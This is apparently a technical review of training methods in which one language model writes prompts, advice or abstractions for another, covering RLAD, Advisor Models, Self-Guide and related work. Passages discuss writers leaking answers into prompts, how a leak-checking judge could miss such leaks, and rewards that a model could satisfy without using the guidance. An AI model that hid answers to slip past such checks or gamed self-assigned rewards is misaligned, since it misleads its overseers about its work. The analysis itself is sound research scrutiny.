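Here u is the average of three ROUGE scores. Suppose summaries A and B have a similarity of 0.6, A and C 0.5, and B and C 0.3. The averages are 0.55 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.40 for C, so GPS returns A without needing a correct answer for comparison.

With the swapping version, consensus slightly raised both accuracy on subjectivity, from 64.62% to 65.10%, and SARI, from 47.25 to 48.10, but it required N calls to each model. Consensus can correct for one bad prompt, but if most of the prompts leak the same wrong answer, the vote will select that answer.

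### Prompt-R1: the writer also gives the final answer

*Prompt-R1* (Liu, Luo et al., 2025) trains a small model, Qwen3-4B, to consult a larger frozen one, GPT-4o-mini. The small model thinks briefly, sends the large model a prompt, reads the reply and may send another prompt. After at most five turns, the small model writes the final answer itself, and GRPO trains it on the result.

The reward for correctness is the word overlap between this answer and the reference answer. It counts only if the small model's format score is 1, the maximum. A complete, readable answer earns 0.6, and each proper exchange with the large model adds 0.4, up to that maximum. The small model therefore has to consult the large one at least once for correctness to count, but the reward doesn't require it to use the reply.

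Here, the model that writes the prompts can state its answer openly, so it doesn't need to hide one in a prompt. This makes it hard to tell good prompting from good problem solving. An experiment that removed each model in turn gives some idea of how much each contributed. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference.

| Test | Large model alone | Small model, without the large one | Both |
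|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.59 | 95.31 | 97.66 |
| DAPO Math (harder mathematics) | 18.75 | 25.00 | 26.56 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA (facts from several articles) | 33.59 | 41.41 | 48.44 |
| HotpotQA (facts from several articles) | 33.59 | 21.88 | 44.53 |
| PopQA (general knowledge) | 25.78 | 8.59 | 28.13 |

On mathematics, the small model did almost as well alone as with the large model. Consulting the large model on GSM8K added about three correct answers, and each test had 128 questions. The large model helped much more on HotpotQA and PopQA, presumably because it stores more facts. The pair averaged 44.01% across six tests, compared with 34.89% for GPT-4o-mini alone, but that gain combines these two different effects.

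The small model can answer correctly even when the large model gives it wrong facts. In the paper's case study, the question is whether the directors of the films *The Carter* and *Alibi for Murder* share a nationality. The large model named Adam Sweeney and Robert A. Stemmle, both American, and the small model correctly answered yes. Liu and colleagues describe this as identifying the directors correctly, but the actual directors were Adam Bhala Lough and D. Ross Lederman, respectively. They are also both American, so the mistake would not have made the small model's answer wrong.

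### Advisor Models: advice for a model that trainers cannot change

In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train small open models to advise commercial ones. In the simplest design, the advisor reads the question and writes advice, and the commercial model (the follower) answers with that advice in its context. In a second design, the follower attempts an answer first, the advisor comments on it, and the follower revises. For software tasks, the advisor gives new advice after every five actions.

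The second design suited a test that required calculating taxes from a long set of rules. GPT-4.1 mini scored 64.8% alone, 52.0% with an untrained advisor and 76.8% with a trained one. The trained advisor also raised GPT-5.2's score from 67.2% to 85.6%, although it had never trained with that model. The test set had only 25 cases, so the size of these gains is uncertain. On software tasks, advice reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's average number of steps from 19.1 to 14.4 without lowering the share of problems it solved. With Gemini 3 Pro, the average fell from 31.7 to 26.3.

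Asawa and colleagues report no check for leakage, and at least one piece of advice contains a finished answer. In this test, the follower writes reviews for people whose preferred length it is not given. Matei, for example, likes reviews of ten words. The trained advisor recommends 8 to 10 words and includes a complete eleven-word review of *Frankenstein* as an example, which the follower could copy to score about 0.91 out of 1. The advisor has also learned how long Matei wants the review to be, which is useful information the follower had no access to. For Alex, who likes reviews of 1,000 words, the advice gives a length and some topics, and the follower has to write the review itself.

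The translation results are more ambiguous. The task was to translate Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, into English. A trained advisor raised GPT-4o mini's score from 33.1 to 45.8 on chrF, a measure of similarity to a reference translation. The advice may have explained how to translate the sentences, or it may have contained the translations themselves. The second explanation is possible because, in a separate experiment, training Qwen2.5-7B directly on the task raised its own score from 31.2 to 42.4. With GPT-5, which already scored 46.2, the advisor added only 1.6 points. Scoring translations written by the advisor alone would help settle the question.

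In the software task, by contrast, training made the advice more like an instruction and less like an answer. Before training, the advisor responded to one bug report with a four-part plan and sample code for a fix. After training, it told the follower to search the project for the word "statistics" and gave the command for it. The advisor had not seen the code, so it had little chance of writing the correct fix, and the reward favoured solving the problem in fewer steps.

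Advice from a 7-billion-parameter advisor did not significantly improve GPT-4o mini's results on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Asawa and colleagues argue that the advisor could add nothing useful because GPT-4o mini was already good at mathematics. Leaking answers would not have helped much either, since the advisor was unlikely to be better than GPT-4o mini at solving the problems.

### Prompting policies: returning to one prompt per task

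The surest way to prevent the writer from leaking the answer is to keep the test question from it. Sayana, Todi and Jash (2026) did this in *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs*, with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the writer and the more capable Gemini 2.5 Flash as the follower. The writer sees a task description and some solved examples, then produces one prompt for the task. The reward is the follower's average score on a sample of questions.

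In most of the reasoning experiments, the writer also reads earlier prompts from a store, along with their scores and a language model's written criticism of the follower's mistakes. New prompts enter the store if they score close to the best of their batch. This combines GEPA's use of written feedback with training by GRPO. It raised final scores by less than 3 points on the two tasks where the researchers measured its effect, but roughly halved the number of training steps needed.

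The largest gains came on two logic tasks. In Web of Lies, the follower uses a chain of statements to work out who is telling the truth. Its accuracy rose from 52.5% to 90.1%, compared with 67.5% for GEPA. In Dyck Languages, it finds the first mistake in a step-by-step check of nested brackets. Accuracy rose from 63.3% to 91.3%, compared with 79.2% for GEPA. Each test had fewer than 50 questions. On simplified customer-service tasks that require several calls to a database, success rose from 73.9% to 91.3% for a shop and from 65.3% to 83.3% for an airline.

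The bracket prompt shows what the writer contributed. In the first version, the follower had to compare each step with its own simulation. The final version also requires the follower to take every character from the original string, because the steps under review may refer to characters that are not there. The added rule addresses a common type of mistake and applies to every question in the task.

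Sayana and colleagues' results make leakage an unlikely explanation, although the study was not designed to measure it. The writer had never seen the questions, so its prompt could not contain the answers. The writer also started from Flash-Lite, which scored only 42.5% on the bracket questions without the learned prompt and 47.5% with it. A version of Flash-Lite had therefore learned to write a procedure that the original could barely use.

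## RLAD: one model proposes an approach and another solves the problem

In GPS, Advisor Models and the prompting policies, the model that received the advice stayed frozen, so it could not learn to use the advice better. RLAD trains both models. The writer proposes an approach to a mathematics problem, the follower solves the problem with that proposal in its context, and both learn from whether the answers are right. Training both can make them work better together, but it risks teaching the follower to solve problems without using the proposal.

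### Reasoning abstractions

Qu and colleagues call their instructions reasoning abstractions, which are short descriptions, in ordinary language, of procedures and facts that help with a problem. An abstraction can be the name of a technique, a useful lemma or a warning about a common mistake. It counts as good if the follower solves the problem more often with it than without it.

The paper's main example is a problem from the 2025 AIME. The task is to find the probability that a random subset of the divisors of 2025 has a least common multiple of 2025, write that probability as m/n in lowest terms, and give m + n.

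The abstraction is to describe each divisor by its exponents. Since 2025 = 3⁴ × 5², every divisor has the form 3ᵃ × 5ᵇ, with a from 0 to 4 and b from 0 to 2, which makes 15 divisors. A least common multiple takes the largest exponent of each prime, so the subset needs at least one divisor with a = 4 and at least one with b = 2.

Of the 2¹⁵ subsets, 2¹² contain no divisor with a = 4, 2¹⁰ contain none with b = 2, and 2⁸ contain neither. So 32,768 − 4,096 − 1,024 + 256 = 27,904 subsets contain both, which gives a probability of 109/128 and an answer of 109 + 128 = 237. In the printed solution, the follower calls the abstraction "the cheatsheet" and takes the exponents from it.

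The abstraction also includes a small worked example, which is wrong. It lists four pairs of exponents for the primes 2 and 5 and explains how to reach a least common multiple of 2³ × 5². No subset of those pairs gives that result, because the only pair with an exponent of 3 for 2 also has an exponent of 3 for 5. The follower used the correct general description and derived the right condition for 2025.

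### Where the first abstractions came from

To obtain abstractions for training, Qu and colleagues had Qwen3 models attempt problems and asked o4-mini, a stronger reasoning model from OpenAI, to summarise what the attempts had in common. In an earlier version of the paper, *Learning to Discover Abstractions for LLM Reasoning*, Qu, Singh and colleagues measured how much such abstractions help followers not trained to use them. On grade-school mathematics, o4-mini's detailed abstractions improved accuracy by about 8% for followers with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, but reduced it by about 5% for one with 0.6 billion. Shorter abstractions from o4-mini, and abstractions from the Qwen models themselves, raised or lowered the 4-billion-parameter follower's accuracy by little more than 1%.

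For a problem about a train passing a running man, one of the short abstractions was to think about the difference between their speeds. *KnowRL* (2026), a later study of hints in reinforcement learning, also warns that overly vague abstractions may not help with difficult problems.

Abstractions helped more on 37 classification tasks outside mathematics. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 50% to 68%, averaged over ten abstractions per task. The paper's text gives the gain as 30%, but that figure uses the best of the ten, chosen by test score. Some abstractions also contain information that the question lacks. One for detecting forged banknotes includes rules with numerical thresholds, such as predicting a fake when a measurement called variance exceeds 4.

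For mathematics, the researchers kept the abstractions that raised GPT-4.1 mini's success rate and trained the abstraction-writing model to imitate them. After this training, it no longer needed help from a stronger model.

### The two rewards

Let y* be the correct answer, and let Acc(y, y*) be 1 if the output y reaches it and 0 otherwise. The rewards are

writer: r(x, z) = average of Acc(y, y*) over the follower's outputs y, given x and z;

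follower: r(x, z, y) = Acc(y, y*) if there is an abstraction, and 0 if there is none.

The writer's reward is the follower's success rate under the abstraction, although the paper's introduction describes it as the improvement in accuracy. The distinction does not matter when comparing two abstractions for the same problem, because the success rate without an abstraction is the same for both. It does matter across problems. An abstraction that lowers success on an easy problem from 0.95 to 0.90 gets a reward of 0.90, while one that raises success on a hard problem from 0.1 to 0.3 gets a reward of 0.3.

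Training alternates between the two models. The follower, Qwen3-1.7B, learns through DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Scoring every abstraction during training would have required too many answers from the follower, so the writer learns in batches. It produces a set of abstractions, the follower's results determine their scores, and the writer trains on the ones that scored well. The writer thus learns from the reward, but without the step-by-step policy gradient that trains the writers in p1 and RLPE.

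### How the partnership can break down

Qu and colleagues identify several ways that simply rewarding right answers can go wrong. The writer may solve the problem itself and pass on the solution. The follower may be so weak that it always fails, or so strong that it always succeeds, and either way the writer gets no signal. The follower may also learn to ignore even useful abstractions.

A simple model shows how an ignored abstraction can stay ignored. Suppose the writer produces a good abstraction with probability p and a bad one otherwise. The follower uses the abstraction with probability h and otherwise works alone. It succeeds 80% of the time with a good abstraction, 20% with a bad one and 50% alone. Its expected success is

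J = 0.5 + 0.6h(p − 0.5).

The derivative with respect to p is 0.6h, so training cannot improve the writer if the follower never uses the abstraction (h = 0). The derivative with respect to h is 0.6(p − 0.5), so if fewer than half of the abstractions are good, training makes the follower use them less, which weakens the signal the writer needs to improve. Starting the writer on abstractions already known to help makes this less likely.

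### Giving no reward without an abstraction

To keep the follower from ignoring the abstraction, Qu and colleagues also train it on problems without one and set the reward for those problems to zero. On these problems only the KL penalty has any effect, and it keeps the follower close to its original behaviour. The follower can increase its reward only by doing better on problems that come with an abstraction.

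This encourages the follower to improve when an abstraction is present, but does not require it to use the abstraction's content. A follower that reasoned more carefully whenever it saw any abstraction would earn just as much reward. The follower's accuracy on AIME 2025 without abstractions also rose, from 33.75% to 38.04%, although it had never earned a reward on problems without them. Qu and colleagues think this is probably some form of generalisation, but do not explain the mechanism.

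They also tested versions of RLAD with parts of the method removed. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2025 with abstractions. The curriculum trains the follower on easy problems, then on medium ones.

| Curriculum | Problems without an abstraction | Average | Best of four abstractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | included, normal reward | 36.51 | 42.29 |
| No | left out | 37.08 | 42.50 |
| No | included, zero reward | 37.50 | 43.33 |
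| Yes | included, zero reward | 42.45 | 48.33 |

The paper calls the zero-reward problems critical for performance, but they added only 0.4 points compared with leaving them out, and 1.0 compared with rewarding them normally. With 30 questions in the test, differences that small could be due to chance. The curriculum, which has nothing to do with whether the follower uses the abstraction, added 5 points.

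### Checking abstractions for answers

RLAD's writer sees each problem, so it can leak the answer, as GPS's writer did. Qu and colleagues tell it not to reveal the solution, and a language model judge checks that the abstraction doesn't contain the answer. They also tested each abstraction from o4-mini by giving it to the base model without the problem. The abstraction passed only if all 16 of the model's answers were wrong.

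That test can catch an abstraction that states the final answer, but it can miss one that gives almost everything else. For the divisor problem, an abstraction might state that the probability is 109/128. A model that had not seen the problem would not know to add the two numbers, so it would be unlikely to answer 237. A follower that had seen the problem would only need to add 109 and 128. A judge that looked only for 237 could also miss this leak. Some leaks would also pass by chance. If the model gets the right answer from the abstraction alone 5% of the time, all 16 attempts still fail in 44% of tests.

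The reward formula contains no penalty for leaking the answer, although the earlier version of the paper mentions one. When a language model sorted the abstractions into types, it found that RLAD training had notably increased the share of procedures that a solver can follow without further insight. One example is a formula that uses logarithms to count the digits of a large power. A general formula isn't a leaked answer, but the writer does more of the solving when it supplies a more complete procedure.

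### Results on competition mathematics

The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Ordinary RL" refers to the same follower trained with DAPO on the same problems, but without abstractions. DeepScaleR Hard is a set of difficult competition problems, and AMC 2023 is an easier competition than AIME.

| Test | Follower | No abstraction | Average over four abstractions | Best of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
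| AIME 2025 | untrained | 33.75 | 36.25 | 40.00 |
| AIME 2025 | ordinary RL | 37.92 | 34.90 | 39.79 |
| AIME 2025 | RLAD | 38.04 | 42.45 | 48.33 |
| DeepScaleR Hard | untrained | 20.21 | 22.14 | 32.50 |
| DeepScaleR Hard | ordinary RL | 21.67 | 21.88 | 33.54 |
| DeepScaleR Hard | RLAD | 23.54 | 24.84 | 35.54 |
| AMC 2023 | untrained | 86.41 | 78.01 | 84.53 |
| AMC 2023 | ordinary RL | 86.41 | 81.99 | 88.44 |
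| AMC 2023 | RLAD | 87.25 | 88.35 | 91.72 |

In the fairest single comparison on AIME 2025, RLAD with an average abstraction scored 42.45% and ordinary RL without one scored 37.92%. Even this 4.5-point gap may overstate RLAD's advantage. Its curriculum added 5 points, and Qu and colleagues do not say whether ordinary RL had the same curriculum. Ordinary RL was also a weak baseline in these experiments, since it lowered the follower's score on AIME 2024 from 48.54% to 44.17%.

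The 48.33% figure is harder to use because the best abstraction was chosen by test score, as was the best of RLPE's ten prompts. If all four abstractions had a 0.5 success rate on a problem and the follower answered 16 times under each, the highest of the four scores would still average about 0.63 by chance. On DeepScaleR Hard, picking the best abstraction added 10 to 12 points for all three followers, including the two that had never trained with abstractions. The project page, *Training LLMs to Discover Abstractions for Solving Reasoning Problems*, labels this column pass@16, which would be a different measure.

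The paper's text reports an average improvement of 44% over DAPO on AIME 2025, but its table does not support this. RLAD's average result is 12% higher than DAPO's 37.92%, and its best-of-four result is 27% higher. The closest match is the 43% improvement from the untrained model's 33.75% to RLAD's best-of-four result of 48.33%, but that is not a comparison with DAPO. The abstract that Qu and colleagues published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026 omits the 44% figure, while a summary of the conference paper on the site Paper Notes still gives it, with the same table values.

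Abstractions can also lower accuracy. They reduced the untrained follower's score on AMC 2023 from 86.41% to 78.01%, and they reduced the scores of the follower trained with ordinary RL on both AMC and AIME. This may be because a model that already solves most problems in its own way has little to gain from another approach and can be distracted by it. After RLAD training, abstractions no longer lowered accuracy. The follower may have learned to use them well, or to disregard them when they did not help. Its AMC scores with and without abstractions differ by only 1.1 points, which is consistent with either explanation.

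### More abstractions or more attempts

Varying the instruction can help the solving model when it gets several attempts at a problem, so someone with a large compute budget has to choose between trying new abstractions and making more attempts.

Qu and colleagues compared ordinary RL with RLAD on AIME 2025, using the same number of solutions for each. The follower trained with ordinary RL answered without abstractions, while RLAD divided its attempts equally among several abstractions. At a budget of n = 16, at least one answer was right for 65% of problems with ordinary RL and 71% with RLAD. At the largest budget, n = 256, the figures were 82% and 87%. The paper defines n as both the number of abstractions and the number of solutions per abstraction, which would mean 65,536 solutions per problem at the largest budget. Since all the listed budgets are square numbers, n may instead be the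 total number of solutions, so that n = 256 could mean 16 abstractions with 16 solutions each.

The two sides of this comparison use differently trained followers, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the abstractions. Testing the RLAD follower with and without abstractions, for the same number of attempts, would isolate that effect.

In another experiment, the researchers varied the number of abstractions, m, and the number of solutions per abstraction, k. Shifting the budget towards abstractions gave better results, especially when the budget was large. Most of the curves fix m × (k − k₀) rather than the total number of solutions, on the grounds that the first k₀ solutions under an abstraction mostly repeat one another. With k₀ = 8 and a budget of 64, one abstraction gets 72 solutions, while 16 abstractions get 192 between them. Only the curve with k₀ = 0 compares equal numbers of solutions,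 and the paper reports an advantage for more abstractions there too.

A test on 90 ARC puzzles, which require inferring a rule from pairs of coloured grids, gives cleaner evidence because the follower, Qwen3-4B, was frozen. Abstractions raised the share of puzzles solved in one attempt from 14.0% to 18.0%, and in 16 attempts from 24.7% to 33.2%. The gain was about twice as large with 16 attempts, as one would expect if different abstractions led to different solutions.

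### Abstractions for a stronger model

The trained writer's abstractions also helped o4-mini, which had never trained with that writer. They raised o4-mini's accuracy on a single attempt from 80.38% to 85.83% and its pass@4 from 84.77% to 90.00%. The abstractions probably didn't help by leaking answers, since the writer is weaker than o4-mini and its answers would be wrong more often.

Qu and colleagues accurately describe this as a weaker model helping a stronger one, but the weaker model had first learned from abstractions that o4-mini wrote after reading several attempts at each problem. Some of what it passed on may have been o4-mini's knowledge, in a form that o4-mini does not produce when it tries to solve a problem directly. A better test would use a weaker model trained without o4-mini.

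### Does the follower do what the abstraction says?

To measure adherence, Qu and colleagues asked o4-mini whether a given solution closely followed a given abstraction, and repeated this for 200 pairs. They compared solutions written with the abstraction to several controls. The later paper shows the results only as a chart, but the earlier version prints the percentages:

| Solution compared with the abstraction | Judged to follow it |
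|---|---|
| written with this abstraction | 43.33% |
| written with no abstraction | 38.75% |
| an earlier, similar solution | 20.42% |
| written with an unrelated abstraction | 16.25% |

The paper emphasises that solutions match the abstraction most often when the follower has seen it, but the rate was only 4.6 points lower when the follower had not. That difference is about one standard error for samples this small, so it could easily be chance. Many abstractions probably describe an approach the follower would have chosen anyway. Even with the abstraction in its context, the follower departed from it in more than half of cases.

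The last row might show a stronger influence. If those solutions answered the same problem under a different abstraction, the drop from 38.75% to 16.25% would mean that the other abstraction led the follower away from its usual approach. The later paper describes the control roughly that way. But the earlier version, which reports the percentages, describes it as an abstraction from a different problem, which a solution could hardly follow.

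Qu and colleagues also converted solutions into vectors and compared them. Solutions written with different abstractions were visibly less alike than solutions written with the same abstraction or with none. So an abstraction can change what the follower writes even if the follower does not carry it out closely.

### One model in both roles

RLAD uses two models, but Qu and colleagues also tried to train a single model to propose an abstraction and then use it to solve the problem. They first fine-tuned the model lightly on examples that each contained a problem, an abstraction and a solution. During the reinforcement learning that followed, the model very quickly lost the ability to propose abstractions.

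The paper mentions this in its discussion of future work, without scores or training curves, but it matters for self-prompting because it is the paper's only experiment in which a model instructs itself. Qu and colleagues made one attempt, with little preparation, and believe that more targeted training beforehand or interventions during reinforcement learning could solve the problem. A later method, self-guidance, gets one model to write guidance for itself.

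They do not test why the abstractions disappeared, but the results with two models suggest a reason. A single model can skip the abstraction and start on the solution. Suppose it is right 86% of the time when it skips the abstraction and 78% of the time when it writes one first, which is roughly the effect abstractions had on the untrained follower on AMC. Outputs without an abstraction then get more reward on average, so training makes them more common. As abstractions become rarer, there are fewer samples in which a better one could increase the reward. This cannot happen with two models, because the system always puts an abstraction into the follower's context.

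The difference in length may have made the problem worse. An abstraction takes a few sentences, while a solution in RLAD's training could run to 16,384 tokens. If one model writes both, most of each update trains it to write solutions, and it may get worse at writing abstractions even if the reward doesn't discourage them.

Two models can also divide the work badly. *ReMA* (2025) trains one model to plan and monitor the reasoning and another to carry it out, on the grounds that a single model often struggles to learn to do both in one call. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) examined the trained pair by measuring how strongly each model's steps affected the reasoning that followed. The planner had taken over the other model's job. The model meant to do the reasoning contributed much less than the planner and often produced blank outputs. Prompting it not to give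 trivial responses only partly helped.

A model can also keep writing an instruction that no longer has any effect. *Plan Before Search* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to list sub-questions before looking for information. One 3-billion-parameter model kept to the required format, but its reasoning was unrelated to the sub-questions it had listed.

### Why a capable model can leave the instruction unused

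Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, study a related problem in a setting simple enough to analyse. A model that can solve a problem in several ways mixes them in its output distribution π(y | x), with no separate variable that selects one. They try to split the model into a router, which samples a strategy z, and a generator, which answers under it, so that

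π(y | x) = Σ r(z | x) g(y | x, z), summed over strategies z.

Here z is a list of 64 numbers instead of a text, but the structure is the same as that of a writer and a follower. The difficulty is that the equation also holds if z has no effect and the generator always answers exactly as the original model would. Since the generator starts as a copy of the original model, training begins almost at this trivial solution, and an objective that only measures whether the output distribution is right does not push the generator away from it.

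Their analysis makes the point precisely. For the standard training objective for such models, with a weight β on the penalty that keeps z predictable from the problem, the loss is

H(Y | X) − (1 − β) I(Y; Z | X) + approximation errors.

H(Y | X) is the uncertainty in the output given the problem, which training cannot change. I(Y; Z | X) is the information about the output that z adds to the problem. At the usual setting, β = 1, this term drops out of the objective, so a strategy that determines the whole solution scores no better than one that has no effect. A smaller β favours an informative z, but in the experiments, lowering β was not enough for the standard objective to recover the strategies.

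Altabaa and Lafferty address this by concentrating training on the tokens that are hard for the original model to predict. For example, one strategy for adding 3, 7, 2 and 8 is to work from left to right, writing 3+7=10, then 10+2=12, then 12+8=20. Another is to add in pairs, writing 3+7=10, then 2+8=10, then 10+10=20. The two first differ at the start of the second sum, and after that nearly every token follows from the ones before it. If all tokens count equally, knowing the strategy improves the average prediction only slightly. Giving more weight to the uncertain token increases the benefit of encoding the strategy in z.

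They tested this on six kinds of simple task, including sorting, addition and linear equations, with three strategies for each. To see whether z had a stable meaning, they reused its value from one problem on another of the same kind and checked whether the model chose the same strategy. With the standard objective, the model still produced valid solutions, but z had little to do with the strategy. With the new objective, the same z usually led to the same strategy on both problems. The results got worse when they put the extra weight on the easily predicted tokens instead.

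The comparison with RLAD holds only in part. Altabaa and Lafferty want to reproduce what a model already does, so z has nothing to add. RLAD is meant to produce more right answers, and a follower that ignores a helpful abstraction loses reward. But the model that writes RLAD's abstraction is given only the problem, so the follower could in principle work out any information about the answer that the abstraction contains. The abstraction helps by saving the follower work or by suggesting an approach it would have missed. As the follower gets better at finding approaches on its own, it loses less by ignoring the abstraction.

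Altabaa and Lafferty suggest that an explicit strategy variable could help reinforcement learning explore different approaches, but they have not tested this. Their models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the tasks had known strategies that a program could recognise. Even on these tasks, the same value of z could stand for different strategies in different kinds of task.

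## Self-guidance: one model that instructs itself before each step

Qu and colleagues tried to train one model to write and follow its own abstractions, but the model soon stopped writing them. Later work on agents has had more success. An agent is a system that takes many actions in a row to complete a task, such as searching a house for a cup or a website for a pair of shoes. A model acting as an agent can write itself a new instruction before each action, taking into account the result of the previous action. If it has opened the same empty drawer three times, the next instruction can be to look elsewhere.

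### Bilevel-LLM: choosing a question before each action

Yan, Song and colleagues (2023) described an early system of this kind, Bilevel-LLM, in *Ask More, Know Better*. It uses three models at each step: a prompt policy picks a question from a short list, GPT-3.5 answers it, and an action policy reads the answer and acts. The prompt policy can't write its own questions because people or GPT-3.5 write the list in advance.

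One example comes from a text version of the cooking game Overcooked. The agent is holding nothing, and the prompt policy picks "How to slice lettuce?" GPT-3.5 lists three steps: fetch a lettuce, put it on the cutting board and slice it. The action policy then moves the agent left.

The two trained policies have different objectives. Write o for what the agent observes, v for GPT-3.5's answer and r for the game's reward:

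action policy: maximise the average of Σ γ₁ᵗ rₜ

prompt policy: minimise the average of Σ γ₂ᵗ H(π(a | oₜ, vₜ))

Both sums run over the steps t of an episode, which is one complete attempt at the task. The discount factors γ₁ and γ₂ are below 1, so later steps count for less. H is the entropy of the action policy, −Σ π(a) log π(a), which measures how evenly the policy spreads probability across actions. With two actions, the entropy is 0.69 if each has a probability of 0.5, and 0.33 if the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1.

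The prompt policy therefore gets a higher reward for a question that makes the action policy more confident, whether or not the favoured action is right. Yan and colleagues rely on the action policy's training to make its confident choices good ones. In a game where the player must find which end of a corridor holds a prize, results were worse when they gave the prompt policy the game's reward instead. One possible reason is that entropy is available at every step, while the prize comes only at the end of the game.

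The other games included the Tower of Hanoi, a walk across a frozen lake with holes in it, and a search through four rooms. *A Bilevel Reinforcement Learning Framework with Language Prior Knowledge* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2025) added ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Bilevel-LLM had the highest average reward in every game. On the Tower of Hanoi it scored 0.95 out of 1, compared with 0.49 for GPT-4, which had no training on the game. An action policy trained without any questions or answers is a fairer comparison. On the frozen lake, that policy needed 1,600 episodes to reach a 95% success rate, and Bilevel-LLM needed 800. A version in which GPT-3.5 wrote its own question for each position needed 1,300.

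Some of GPT-3.5's printed advice is wrong. Its route across the frozen lake goes right, right, down, down, right, and the last move leads into a hole. Its plan for the Tower of Hanoi puts the largest disc on top of the smallest, which the rules forbid. But both plans begin with good moves, and an action policy that learns from the game's rewards, unlike one whose weights are frozen, can learn where the advice stops being useful.

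### Learning to write between attempts

*Retroformer* (Yao, Heinecke and colleagues, 2023) trains a 7-billion-parameter model that composes its own text, but only between attempts at a task. The model reads the record of a failed attempt and writes a reflection on what went wrong. A frozen GPT-3 or GPT-4 then tries again with the reflection in its context. The trained model's reward is the change in total reward from one attempt to the next, Gᵢ₊₁ − Gᵢ.

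With GPT-3 as the follower and one retry, reflections from a trained model raised success on ALFWorld to 97.8%, compared with 76.9% for reflections from an untrained model. Training made almost no difference on WebShop, a simulated online shop, where success after four retries was 36% with training and 35% without. Bi-NAC, a later method from *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, trains both a critic to write feedback and the model that receives it to use it. Its 2-billion-parameter model scored 46.6% on competition mathematics, compared with 41.4% for a 3-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO.

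### How Self-Guide works

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, use a single model throughout. Their method, Self-Guide, has the model assess its progress before each action:

zₜ sampled from π(z | hₜ₋₁, oₜ)

aₜ sampled from π(a | hₜ₋₁, oₜ, zₜ)

Here h is the history of the episode, z is the guidance and a is the action. The same weights produce the guidance and the action in two separate calls. In the first call, the model sees its actions so far and writes two lines, one giving a brief reason and the other a label for the latest step. The label is "positive" if the step clearly helped, "negative" if it wasted time or did harm, and "neutral" otherwise. In the second call, the model sees the label and the reason and chooses the next action. The guidance evaluates the last step more than it directs the next one, but the model reads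 it before acting, as it would any other instruction.

The table follows an invented episode in this format. The task is to clean a cup and put it in a cabinet.

| Latest action | Reason | Label | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| go to the counter | The agent has found a cup. | positive | take the cup |
| take the cup | The agent is holding the object it needs. | positive | go to the cabinet |
| go to the cabinet | The cup is still dirty. | negative | go to the sink |
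| go to the sink | The agent can now clean the cup. | positive | clean the cup |
| clean the cup | Only the cabinet remains. | positive | go to the cabinet |
| go to the cabinet | The agent can put the cup away. | positive | put the cup in the cabinet |

In this episode the guidance helps most on the third line, where it turns the agent back before it puts a dirty cup away.

Training can also use the labels as a reward. A positive label is worth 0.1, a neutral one 0 and a negative one −0.1, and the reward for the episode is

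R = R_env + λ Σ rₜ,

where R_env is the environment's own reward, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure, and rₜ is the value of the label at step t. The invented episode has five positive labels and one negative, so with λ = 1 it earns 1 + 0.4 = 1.4.

The weight λ changes during the 100 steps of training. It is 0 for the first 40 steps, so at first the model only reads its guidance. It rises to 1 between steps 40 and 50, stays there until step 70, and falls back towards 0 by step 80. Wang and colleagues call this a trust schedule, because the labels count only after the model has had time to learn to write useful ones.

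Wang and colleagues describe the labels as step-level rewards, but GRPO receives only their sum and gives the whole episode one advantage. The negative label on the third line therefore does not penalise that mistake any more than the good actions around it. The labels help when every episode in a group fails. The environment's rewards would then all be 0 and produce no update, but with the labels GRPO can still favour the failures in which the agent seemed to make more progress.

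### Reading the guidance and being rewarded for it

Wang and colleagues tested Self-Guide on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a text simulation of simple science experiments. The table gives success rates after training, in per cent. In the column headed "Guidance read", λ stays at 0 throughout.

| Test | Model | GRPO | Guidance read | Guidance read and rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Qwen3-1.7B | 72.7 | 81.3 | 89.8 |
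| ALFWorld | Qwen3-4B | 86.7 | 91.4 | 96.9 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen2.5-7B | 83.6 | 92.2 | 95.3 |
| ScienceWorld | Qwen3-1.7B | 42.6 | 49.3 | 52.1 |
| ScienceWorld | Qwen3-4B | 59.3 | 62.6 | 65.0 |
| ScienceWorld | Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0 | 72.5 | 75.4 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B | 32.0 | 49.2 | 56.3 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-4B | 71.9 | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.6 | 76.6 | 80.5 |

Reading the guidance added an average of 8.2 points across the nine rows, and using it as a reward added another 4.1, so about two thirds of the improvement needs no self-assigned reward. Some of the smaller differences may be chance. The WebShop percentages are all consistent with a test of 128 episodes. If that was the test size, Qwen3-4B's final 0.8 points came from one extra success.

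The guidance also adds a model call before each action, so part of the 8.2 points may come from more thinking rather than from the assessment. A control with equally long notes that assess nothing would separate the two effects.

In one case, changing the training algorithm made a larger difference than adding Self-Guide. With DAPO, the variant of GRPO that RLAD used, Qwen3-1.7B had a baseline of 72.2% on WebShop and reached 78.1% with Self-Guide. With GRPO, it reached only 56.3% even with the full method.

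Before any training, guidance raised Qwen3-4B's success rate from 20.3% to 58.6% on ALFWorld, but only from 11.3% to 17.6% on WebShop. Among failed WebShop episodes, the share in which the agent bought something without selecting any required option fell from 69.1% to 21.6%, but the share in which it kept repeating the same search rose from 17.5% to 67.8%. Guidance that consists mostly of a negative verdict can steer the model away from a hasty purchase without giving it a better way to choose a product.

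The timing of the reward mattered too. Wang and colleagues compared several schedules, in runs whose scores match those of Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop.

| Use of the labels as a reward | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Full weight from the first step | 39.7 |
| Never | 49.2 |
| From step 40, with no reduction at the end | 53.2 |
| Full schedule | 56.3 |

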